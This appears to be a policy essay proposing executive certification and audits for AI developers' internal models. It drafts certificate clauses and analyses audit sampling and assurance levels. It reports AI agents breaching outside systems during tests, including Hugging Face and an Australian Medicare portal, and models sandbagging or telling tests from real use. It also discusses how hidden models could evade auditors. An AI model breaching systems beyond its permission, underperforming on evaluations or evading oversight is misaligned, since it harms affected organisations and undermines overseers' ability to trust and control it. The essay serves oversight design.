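Cunningham mainly argues that good internal controls do not guarantee accurate accounts, and that a company with weak controls may still report the right figures. He cites a review by the Center for Audit Quality, an association of audit firms, which examined companies that had to withdraw and correct their accounts between 2013 and 2022. Depending on the year, only 8 to 26 per cent of the control reports issued beforehand mentioned an accounting problem that led to the correction. In most years, 50 to 60 per cent of the companies reported a serious weakness in their controls afterwards.

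Companies don't always fix a weakness after finding it. Of 733 companies that reported serious weaknesses up to 2006, only 59 per cent fixed them within a year, and 30 per cent were still reporting the same weakness three years later.

Cunningham also argues that the Act has not materially reduced errors, citing the number of corrected accounts. That number peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and was 479 in 2024, 10 per cent more than in 2023. His figures allow a more favourable reading. The early peak may partly reflect better checking, because a company can correct only the errors that somebody finds. The total fell by 73 per cent from 2006 to 2024, while the number of public companies has fallen by about 38 per cent since the Act. Cunningham also had a reason to stress the Act's failures, because he was supporting a bill to exempt more low-revenue companies from the audit of their controls.

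His account of how the audits go wrong is still useful for AI. He says that companies design controls to be easy to audit rather than effective, and that audit teams document controls when they could be working on difficult accounting questions. An AI developer could similarly keep perfect approval records for its declared models while one team ran a model that had never entered the approval system. An auditor who checked only the records would report that the controls worked.

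In the Act's early years, compliance cost larger companies an average of $7.3 million and smaller ones $1.5 million. More recently, companies have budgeted an average of about $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year. Because the burden is heaviest for small companies, Congress and the SEC have exempted many of them from the auditor's report on controls. In 2020, managements issued 6,205 assessments but auditors issued only 3,142 reports, so about half of companies had only management's own assessment.

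### How much fraud nobody discovers

The share of frauds that regulators catch is hard to measure because nobody can count the hidden ones. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated it in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. When it collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search for old frauds, and journalists and investors became suspicious of those clients.

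Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then

chance of detection = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

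For example, if 2 per cent of ordinary companies and 6 per cent of former Andersen clients were caught committing fraud, ordinary scrutiny would find only a third of frauds.

The estimate varied with the definition of fraud. It was 29 per cent for frauds that auditors exposed, 34 per cent for corrections to accounts that fixed more than clerical errors, 47 per cent for lawsuits over securities fraud, and 52 per cent for SEC enforcement cases. The method works best for the first two, because new auditors were well placed to find those problems. Combining these two gave a best estimate of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent.

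The result would be misleading if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients. Dyck and colleagues checked this with eight measures of fraud or its likelihood for 1998 to 2000 and found that Andersen's clients were no worse than others. Between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups' detection rates were not significantly different. The other assumption, that the scrutiny exposed every fraud, is probably too generous. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the true chance of detection is below a third. Dyck and colleagues also mention Zakolyukina, who used a very different method, a statistical model of chief executives' behaviour, and estimated the chance of detecting manipulated accounts at only 6 per cent.

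The one-third estimate implies that about 10 per cent of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. Courts did not prove most of this fraud, because the companies settled the lawsuits. About 41 per cent of companies misreported their accounts in some way beyond clerical errors, though often not seriously.

Dyck and colleagues also calculate how much fraud the Act would have to prevent to justify its cost. They estimate that a fraud destroys about 15.6 per cent of a company's share value on average. The US stock market was worth $16 trillion in 2004, so reducing the share of fraudulent companies from 10 to 9 per cent would save about $25 billion a year. Compliance cost about $19.9 billion, at $3.8 million for each of 5,226 companies. The Act would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented one fraud in ten. They say they can't tell whether it did, because the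 frauds they studied began before it passed.

Their estimate should worry AI regulators who plan to rely on occasional discoveries. If a regulator found a third of hidden models, the chance of punishment would be one in nine under the earlier assumptions about proof and fines. A $1.2 billion fine would then cost the company $133 million on average, less than the assumed $200 million gain from hiding the model.

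The actual chance of finding a hidden model could easily be lower. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, and auditors, investors and journalists compare them with other evidence, yet most frauds in the study escaped notice. Far fewer outsiders are looking for an internal model.

### Which AI developers the Act covers

Executives at several AI developers already sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have been publicly listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if the term excludes larger companies that also build frontier models.

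OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). By November, observers expected it to list in 2027 at the earliest (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic's officers will probably sign their first certificates with the annual report for 2026, due in early 2027. Under the SEC's usual rules, a newly listed company doesn't need to report on its financial controls under section 404 until its second annual report, so an auditor's first opinion on Anthropic's controls may not appear until 2028. The company is far too big for the permanent exemptions. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its revenue at $16.96 billion in the third quarter of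 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour, which is more than the $7.3 million that larger companies once spent on compliance.

Ordinary shareholders will have little power to demand more. The Tech Portal reports that the seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes, and that the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Nasdaq doesn't require a company controlled this way to have a majority of independent directors, but section 301 still requires an independent audit committee. That committee may be the only group at such a company that can question the founders about their certificates and is legally required to be independent of them.

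The Act applies to companies because they sell securities to the public, not because their products are dangerous. OpenAI can therefore run models as powerful as Anthropic's without giving the SEC a certificate. Cunningham reports that the number of large private companies in the United States has grown from about 2,000 to 12,000 since the Act, partly because of the cost of regulation. A certification law for AI should apply to developers based on their models or computing power, so that they can't avoid it by staying private.

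Even at a listed developer, officers could truthfully certify the accounts while the company hid a model. In the 120-day example, the accounts would include the cost of the chips, electricity and staff that the model used, probably under research and development. The financial controls would confirm that the company paid the right amounts and recorded them in the right quarter. Auditors wouldn't need to know which model the chips ran. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and a single undeclared model would not stand out in spending on this scale. Discovery of the model would not force the company to correct its accounts, so section 304 would not require its officers to repay their bonuses.

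The section 302 certificate covers the whole report, not just the accounts. The Paypers notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. If a listed developer gave a similarly general warning in its annual report while its officers knew that a hidden model had already caused serious trouble, the report could be misleading.

Investors have also won settlements over hidden lawbreaking at companies whose accounts were accurate. Dyck and colleagues describe the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not disclosed that illegal price-fixing was inflating its revenue. In their earlier data, 35 per cent of securities fraud cases involved failure to disclose another violation of the law.

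To use this route against a developer that hid a model, investors or the SEC would have to show that the omission was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The penalty under California's law would rarely be large enough to make it material. The $2 million maximum in the 120-day example is about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A fine based on worldwide turnover, or an order to stop using the successor model, would be much more likely to be material. The certificate would still not give the regulator a list of models. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint from February 2026, therefore proposes separate certification and independent audits for AI developers.

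A listing might also deter concealment because a fall in share price can be a far heavier penalty than one imposed by a court. Dyck and colleagues use an estimate that companies lose 25 per cent of their share value when a fraud comes to light, mostly through damage to their reputation. For a developer worth $1 trillion, even a 1 per cent fall would be a loss of $10 billion, 50 times the assumed gain from hiding the model. But share prices fall after an accounting fraud partly because investors expect lower profits. Some investors who learned that a developer had secretly built a better model than its rivals might expect higher profits and buy more shares.

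## Writing an executive certification for internal AI use

A government that wants certified facts about internal AI use needs a certificate separate from the one that listed companies sign for investors. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act bill requires such a certificate, so drafters have no AI law to copy.

Two guides cover most of what the certificate should contain. Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers should answer about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Maheshwari and colleagues describe what evidence a report on internal use should include and when a company should update the report. Both guides are written for companies that want to report well. Most of the content of the specimen below comes from them, but its wording is designed for a company that may have something to hide.

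### Which models, which months and what goes on the list

> Clause 1. This certificate covers every AI model that the company, its subsidiaries or anyone working for them ran during the period, unless the regulator has exempted that kind of model in writing.

Charnock and colleagues would cover models that do privileged work, such as writing training code. Maheshwari and colleagues would cover any system that is riskier than everything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safety features or was trained in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. Both tests are sensible for deciding how much a company should write about a model, but the company applies them itself, so it could leave a model out by judging it no riskier than its public ones. Clause 1 covers every model, and only the regulator can grant exemptions, for instance for spam filters and other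 small models.

The word "ran" is deliberately broad, because "deployed" might leave out a model that the company was still training or testing. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian government website in June 2026 was still in training and evaluation, and the similar incidents at Anthropic happened during tests. Mentioning subsidiaries and contractors avoids the mistake of the INF Treaty's negotiators, who never asked about missiles in East Germany.

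> Clause 2. The period is 1 April to 30 June. The certificate includes models that the company stopped running or deleted before 30 June, and is due by 15 July.

If a certificate described only the last day of the quarter, a company could switch off a model on 29 June and truthfully omit it. The short deadline also matters because it makes the company sign while the hidden model is still running. If the model in the 120-day example started on 1 April, the certificate would be due on day 106. If the company had two months to prepare it, the 120 days would be over before anyone had to sign.

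> Clause 3. Annex A lists every covered model, with the model it was built from, the date of first use and the team responsible. The company told the regulator about each model before staff began using it for their work, except where Annex A states otherwise.

The second sentence is the most important in the certificate because it turns an omission into a false statement. The third sentence sets an earlier deadline than the quarterly one. A company that hides a model on day 1 knows that within 106 days its officers will have to lie about it or admit they gave no notice.

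Maheshwari and colleagues would let a company with several similar models report only on the riskiest, with a note explaining why the same argument covers the others. The annexes on capabilities and safeguards can use this approach, which saves a lot of writing. Annex A still has to cover every model, because otherwise the regulator wouldn't see the ones the company considers less risky. Near-identical variants could share one row, with a count. It also helps to record which model each variant came from. Charnock and colleagues point out that knowing a model's family lets outsiders infer what safety training it probably received.

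### What the officers can say about capabilities, uses and safeguards

> Clause 4. Annex B gives the result of every test for dangerous capabilities that anyone ran on a covered model during the period, including unfinished tests. It also identifies each area in which a covered model is substantially more capable than the company's released models.

Officers can certify what tests found, but not that a model lacks an ability. Models sometimes "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in tests, and Maheshwari and colleagues treat this as a weakness in any claim that a model lacks an ability. The clause requires the results of every test because a company could otherwise run ten, report only the three most reassuring, and still make no false statement.

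The certificate lists no benchmarks because they go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Maheshwari and colleagues suggested FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as one way to tell leading models apart. By September its owner, Epoch AI, had declared the hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Regulators could keep a list of benchmarks outside the certificate and revise it each year. Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest measurements that a company can make only in-house, such as the fraction of its own software tasks that a model can complete. These are harder to compare between companies, but they test the model on the code it works with.

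> Clause 5. Annex C describes the work done by covered models, how long they ran without human direction, which systems they could reach, and what share of their changes to training pipelines a human expert reviewed.

A training pipeline is the code and data that a company uses to build its next model. The share of pipeline changes that an expert reviews is one of four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would prioritise, though they suggest it may belong in private reports because it could expose gaps in oversight. Numbers like this make a certificate easier to enforce, because an auditor can compare a claim such as "experts reviewed 80 per cent of changes" with the logs. A prosecutor could hardly show that a claim as vague as "staff use the model for coding assistance" is false.

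> Clause 6. Annex D lists the safeguards on each covered model, the date the company last tested them, and the results. It also lists every known occasion when a covered model acted outside its permissions, whether or not it did harm.

The officers don't certify that the safeguards work, because they may be wrong about that in good faith. For example, Maheshwari and colleagues mention that Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning at least twice, which can make the reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour. An officer who had certified that the company never did this would have made an honest mistake.

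Maheshwari and colleagues want a "deliberately low" threshold for including misbehaviour, so that reports contain warning signs as well as confirmed failures. The regulator must then avoid treating a long list as an admission of guilt, or companies will keep fewer records. Details of how a company vets and monitors its staff should go in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit them. If a company leaves out evidence, it should explain why. METR did this when it assessed GPT-5, explaining that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary.

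### The knowledge qualifier

Suppose 500 people at a developer can start a model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per quarter of forgetting to register one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the list is complete is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. An officer who gave an unqualified certification of completeness would sign a false statement in about two quarters out of five, even if everyone was honest. If that could mean prison, sensible officers would refuse to sign, and the company might have to find someone who was reckless or pay someone very well to take the risk.

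The usual remedy is a knowledge qualifier, such as "based on my knowledge", but this rewards officers for knowing little. American law limits this defence somewhat. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court explained that a person can count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule might not apply to an officer who never set up a way of hearing about new models, because they may never have suspected anything specific.

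Sarbanes-Oxley's answer was to make officers vouch for the company's controls as well as its accounts. The specimen does the same for models.

> Clause 7. The company has procedures to find every covered model and every incident that belongs in these annexes. I have examined how those procedures worked during the period. Annex E lists the weaknesses I know of and any relevant records that nobody searched.

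> Clause 8. I have asked each person who signed a statement in Annex F whether anything is missing, and have recorded every doubt that remains. Based on my knowledge after these inquiries, this certificate is accurate and complete.

Much of the certification concerns what the officer did personally, so that part needs no qualifier such as "to my knowledge." Prosecutors failed to prove what HealthSouth's chief executive knew, but if a chief executive falsely certified having asked the head of computing a question, the head of computing could testify that the chief executive never asked.

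The qualifier should protect only the person who signs. The company itself makes the statements in clauses 3 to 6, and it could owe a civil penalty for omitting a model even if no senior officer knew. The penalty would be smaller if the company promptly reported its own error.

Someone who doesn't report to the managers running the models also has to test the procedures in clause 7. Large listed companies generally have an internal audit team that examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Audits of the surrounding systems suit this certificate best because they cover who can access unreleased models and how their use is monitored. They also cost less than tests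 of the models and go out of date more slowly.

Many companies plan internal audits once a year. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases about 110 days apart, so a leading developer's auditors should check its list of models every quarter. They will need access to logs, code and staff. Unlike the outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act bill, they don't have to know what to request. A wholly in-house team leaks less information but is less independent than a wholly external one, so Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with outside specialists working under a chief auditor employed by the company. They also mention the difficulty of staying independent in a founder-run company. At such a company, the board's audit committee should appoint the chief auditor and have sole power to dismiss them.

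The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to decide who assures the board that risk management is adequate. It lets each company choose the form of that assurance, so a developer could comply without an internal audit team.

### Who signs, and who has to answer to them

> Clause 9. The chief executive, the head of research and the chief information security officer each sign a separate copy. Annex F contains signed statements from the managers responsible for training, testing, computing and security, and from outside firms that ran covered models for the company.

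The chief executive has the authority to fix problems, and the head of research is likely to know which models exist. Either may own enough shares to profit from a hidden model. The security officer usually has less to gain, and must know about a model to protect it. If one of the three refuses to sign, the company should file the certificate without that signature, which would alert the regulator.

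The statements in Annex F make concealment harder to organise. Suppose hiding a model requires false statements from 12 managers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses or reports it is 72 per cent. In practice, managers influence one another, and a loyal group may all sign. To reduce that influence, managers should send their statements directly to the internal auditors, with copies to the officers.

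A manager's statement should describe a check that someone carried out, not just what the manager believes. The incidents at Anthropic happened because a test environment that was supposed to be sealed had a live internet connection. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, knew about the connection. Both could have sincerely signed a statement that the environment was sealed. If the statement had instead said that a named engineer tried to reach the internet from inside the environment on a given date, someone would have had to run that test before it could be signed truthfully.

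> Clause 10. If the company has reason to believe that this certificate was wrong, it will tell the regulator within 72 hours and send a corrected certificate within 14 days. Within 72 hours, it will also tell any organisation affected by an incident, through a contact who can act on the information.

The 14 days come from Maheshwari and colleagues, who propose giving companies that long to update their argument that a model is safe once new evidence undermines it. The 72 hours match New York's deadline for reporting safety incidents.

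### How the certificate would have worked in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered late that their own agents had entered other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training and testing, and in mid-August it found that an experimental model it never meant to release had entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

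Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* states that the agent accessed the portal on 18 June. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long", and OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

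OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. It found a fourth incident in August.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told those affected |
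|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI | Mid-August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Announced its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | April onwards | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September |

Under the specimen's timetable, certificates would have been due on 15 April and 15 July. The April certificate would have omitted Anthropic's January incident, and the July ones would have omitted the Medicare incident and Anthropic's earliest incident from April. Nothing public suggests that any officer would have been lying. Without a knowledge qualifier, the officers would have been liable for events their companies had not yet discovered. Adding only a qualifier would have protected them from that liability but left the regulator misinformed.

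Clause 7 might have changed this, because both companies already held the records that revealed the incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs within a few days of OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents, one of them about three months old. Having to sign a quarterly statement about which records nobody had searched would have given its officers a reason to search much sooner.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records and missed a set of them. Staff discovered the gap while assembling records for METR's planned review of the incidents, which led them to the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing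 for the outside review exposed the error before the review took place, a benefit of audits that a count of the auditor's own findings would not include.

The duty to correct would have made the clearest difference in Australia. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident on 15 August, clause 10 would have required it to tell the agency by 18 August, 23 days earlier than it did. Anthropic told the first three organisations within three days, so the deadline is achievable. The instruction to use a suitable contact also matters, because Services Australia did not report the incident to the government's cybersecurity centre until five days after the email.

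In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, and the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it, according to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Clause 6 would have required OpenAI to list the incident whether or not it thought the public needed to know.

All these incidents affected somebody outside the company, and two were discovered because of a third. They are a fair test of clauses 6, 7 and 10, but they don't test clause 3 because a hidden research model may not harm anyone outside the company.

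### Whether signing makes people more honest

Besides its legal effect, signing might make people think about honesty and so tell the truth more often. The best-known evidence for this turned out to be unreliable. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty before filling in a form rather than after. In their largest study, car insurance customers who signed first declared about 10 per cent more miles, which would have raised their premiums.

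Several government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the original researchers and two others published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, which found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people or in a direct repeat with 1,235. The following year the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

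That dispute was only about where to put the signature. Larger trials have tested declarations of honesty themselves. Kettle and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, showed Guatemalan taxpayers short messages just before they filed their returns online, including a declaration of honesty and a warning about penalties. The trial included 627,242 taxpayers, and none of the messages changed the average amount of tax they declared.

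Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, which tested 21 oaths on 21,506 British and American participants who could earn more in a game by under-reporting their income. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best.

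A regulator could easily add an oath to the certificate, but shouldn't expect much from it. The players were risking small sums in a game, while an officer who hides a model may have millions at stake and colleagues who want the officer to lie. The wording should mainly establish what the officer checked and which statement would be false if the officer had hidden a model.

### How other certificates have fared

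Charnock and colleagues name the New York Department of Financial Services as a recipient of reports on internal AI use. Since 2018, the department has required the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to certify every year that they complied with its cybersecurity rules. Each firm's highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer now sign the certification, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

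The department has punished false certificates. In 2021 National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million, partly because it had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing a required login protection. The cruise company Carnival, which held a licence to sell insurance, paid $5 million in 2022 in a case that included improper certificates for three years. In both cases, the department discovered the improper certificates while investigating break-ins by hackers. A hidden AI model might never prompt such an investigation.

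In 2023, New York changed its rules so that officers who cannot honestly certify compliance can instead file an acknowledgement that the company fell short, with a list of the failures and a timetable for fixing them. Annex E in the specimen has a similar purpose, since an officer who can admit a weakness has less reason to sign something false. But certifying once a year would be far too slow for AI models. A company that broke the rules in January need not certify anything about that month until April of the following year.

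The US defence department concluded that contractors' own assessments were not enough. Contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, and for years they scored themselves. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the rules consistently. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, close to the maximum of 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025.

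Under the department's newer scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, many of these contractors need an outside assessment every three years. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment, with wider use of outside assessors scheduled from November 2026. A senior official of the contractor must still affirm compliance every year. MORSECORP's first score might have been an honest mistake, but its eleven-month delay in correcting it after the consultant's warning is harder to excuse. That delay is why clause 10 sets a deadline.

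From 2024, companies selling software to US federal agencies had to attest that they followed secure development practices, on a form signed by the chief executive or somebody with authority to bind the company. Agencies could ask for supporting evidence, but by default they needed only the signed form. President Biden ordered a system for checking the attestations in January 2025, and President Trump cancelled it that June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it unproven and burdensome, though agencies may still use the form. Without routine checks, the requirement's defenders had little evidence of improved security to justify the burden. The requirement also rested on executive memoranda, which a new administration can withdraw without Congress. An AI certificate would last longer if a statute required it and the regulator published how often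 audits found errors.

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that large penalties can fail to deter cheating. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency to sell a car, and the agency relies largely on the manufacturer's own tests and statements. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. It did so despite a maximum civil penalty of $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that the agency first identified.

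In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from Volkswagen cars on ordinary roads and found that they polluted far more than in the laboratory. The company misled regulators about the reason for more than a year before admitting the truth in September 2015. It later paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and Oliver Schmidt, who had run its environmental office in Michigan, was sentenced to seven years in prison.

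The researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without its permission because the cars, unlike internal models, were on sale. The fraud also shows that a certificate can mislead even when its test results are real. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to report how well their models can tell a test from ordinary use. A model that can tell the difference might behave better in tests without anyone at the company intending it. For clause 4, evaluators should therefore run some tests in the company's normal working systems, on tasks that look like everyday work.

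## Planning audits that raise the risk of being caught

An officer tempted to sign a false certificate will want to know what an auditor would examine. Most audits start from information the company supplies, such as the list of models in Annex A of the specimen. The auditor checks some of the entries against logs, code and interviews with staff. This can make it risky to describe a model falsely, but not to leave one off the list.

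### What a sample can and cannot catch

Suppose a company declares 40 deployments, each a use of a model for one kind of work, and has misdescribed two of them. It might have reported that engineers approve every code change when the models actually work unsupervised. The auditor picks 10 deployments at random. The first misdescribed deployment has 30 chances in 40 of escaping the sample, and if it does, the second has 29 chances in 39. Therefore

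chance of meeting at least one = 1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 44%

If the company keeps both false descriptions for a year and the auditor draws a new sample of 10 each quarter, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. To reach 95 per cent in a single visit, the auditor would have to examine 31 of the 40. Choosing the sample well usually takes less work. If both false descriptions are among the 15 deployments with the widest permissions, an auditor who picks 10 of those 15 has about a 90 per cent chance of examining at least one.

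The auditor also has to recognise a false description. If auditors notice only half of those they examine, the 44 per cent falls to about 24 per cent. False descriptions are hardest to recognise when auditors have to rely on how a model behaves in tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that evaluators can learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tested. Logs and permissions are easier to check, so they are a better place to start.

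Now suppose the company also runs a 41st deployment, on a model that it never declared. An auditor who picks from the declared list can never pick it, even by examining all 40 declared deployments every quarter. Auditors call checking whether a list leaves anything out a test of "completeness", and they do it by starting from evidence outside the list. A financial auditor checks that recorded sales are real by picking sales from the accounts and looking for the deliveries, but checks that no sales are missing by picking deliveries and looking for them in the accounts. Similarly, an auditor of AI deployments could start with an access log, a cloud computing invoice or a researcher's work last month, and ask which declared model it involved.

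*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a related mistake "portfolio blindness". An auditor may correctly find that a company controls its flagship product well but miss a riskier internal model with broader permissions. That finding would mislead anyone who applied it to the whole company.

The problem also changes the earlier calculation of how many companies to audit. With a $200 million gain and a $1.2 billion fine, auditing slightly more than one company in six was enough to deter concealment if every audit found the hidden model. If an audit finds a hidden model only a quarter of the time, the regulator has to audit slightly more than two companies in three. If it finds one less than a sixth of the time, even auditing every company would not be enough.

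### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them. At the highest, they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor works with | Undeclared models | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
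|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of one system and the company's own statements | Missed | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Missed | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Major training runs found, if computing records are good enough | Possibly early 2027 |
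| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Even fairly small hidden runs found | Possibly late 2027 |

Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but a company could still defeat it by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with others. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The dates they give for achieving both levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

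They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Both would help against misleading descriptions. An AAL-2 auditor can repeat some of the company's tests, compare its policies with what staff do and notice if it has reported only its best results. Neither level is designed to find an undeclared model, but an AAL-2 auditor sees some records of how the company allocates its computing, so they might find one that the company hid carelessly.

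The main obstacles to the higher levels are the shortage of qualified auditors and the lack of reliable tools for compute accounting, which means reconciling the work a company's chips could have done with the uses it has declared. Money is a smaller obstacle, since an audit costing several million dollars a year would take up roughly an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

### What METR saw at four companies

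METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is one of the most thorough attempts so far to assess internal models across several companies. It ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to models and told it how staff used them and how quickly AI was progressing internally.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

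METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, so it objected to redactions only when it had strong reasons and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. These choices, like the companies' right to withdraw silently, probably helped keep four competitors in the pilot, but they also make the report a weak deterrent.

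METR reports that each company gave it access to its most capable internal model or models. The report's executive summary doesn't describe any check that companies weren't withholding a more capable one. Checking would have been difficult because METR relied on the companies to tell it which models existed. A company's most capable model could also change during the assessment. Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after the assessment period began.

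A future exercise could at least ask a senior officer of each company to sign a statement naming the company's most capable model on the first and last days of the exercise, so that leaving out a better model would make the statement false. The regulator should also learn the name of any company that withdraws.

### When to visit and whom to question

An auditor who visits once a year on a random date, and looks only at what is running that day, has about a one-in-three chance of arriving during the 120 days in the main example. At least one quarterly visit would fall within the 120 days, but if the company knows the dates, it can switch the model off for the week of the visit. Auditors should vary the dates and read the logs from earlier months, which can reveal a model that is no longer running.

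Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, review training runs and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. This schedule is sensible for an honest company, but a company hiding a model won't report that it has started training or using it, so no review is triggered. A regime therefore needs some visits that don't depend on the company's reports.

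The audit should cover the whole company, including subsidiaries and contractors. Auditors need the right to follow up on anything they discover outside the original scope. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, much as the IAEA's board can act when a state fails to account for its nuclear material. Without such a rule, a company with something to hide may do better by refusing access.

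Interviews are one of the few ways to learn of a model that appears in no record. Suppose a developer has 600 researchers, of whom 60 know about a hidden model. An auditor who interviews 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If each interviewee who knows has a one-in-twenty chance of admitting it, the auditor has only about a 14 per cent chance of hearing about the model, but four rounds of interviews in a year would raise this to 45 per cent. These odds no longer hold if the developer chooses the interviewees, because it can choose people who don't know about the model.

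This is why the auditor should pick the interviewees and talk to them in private. An employee who tells the auditor about a hidden model also needs protection from retaliation.

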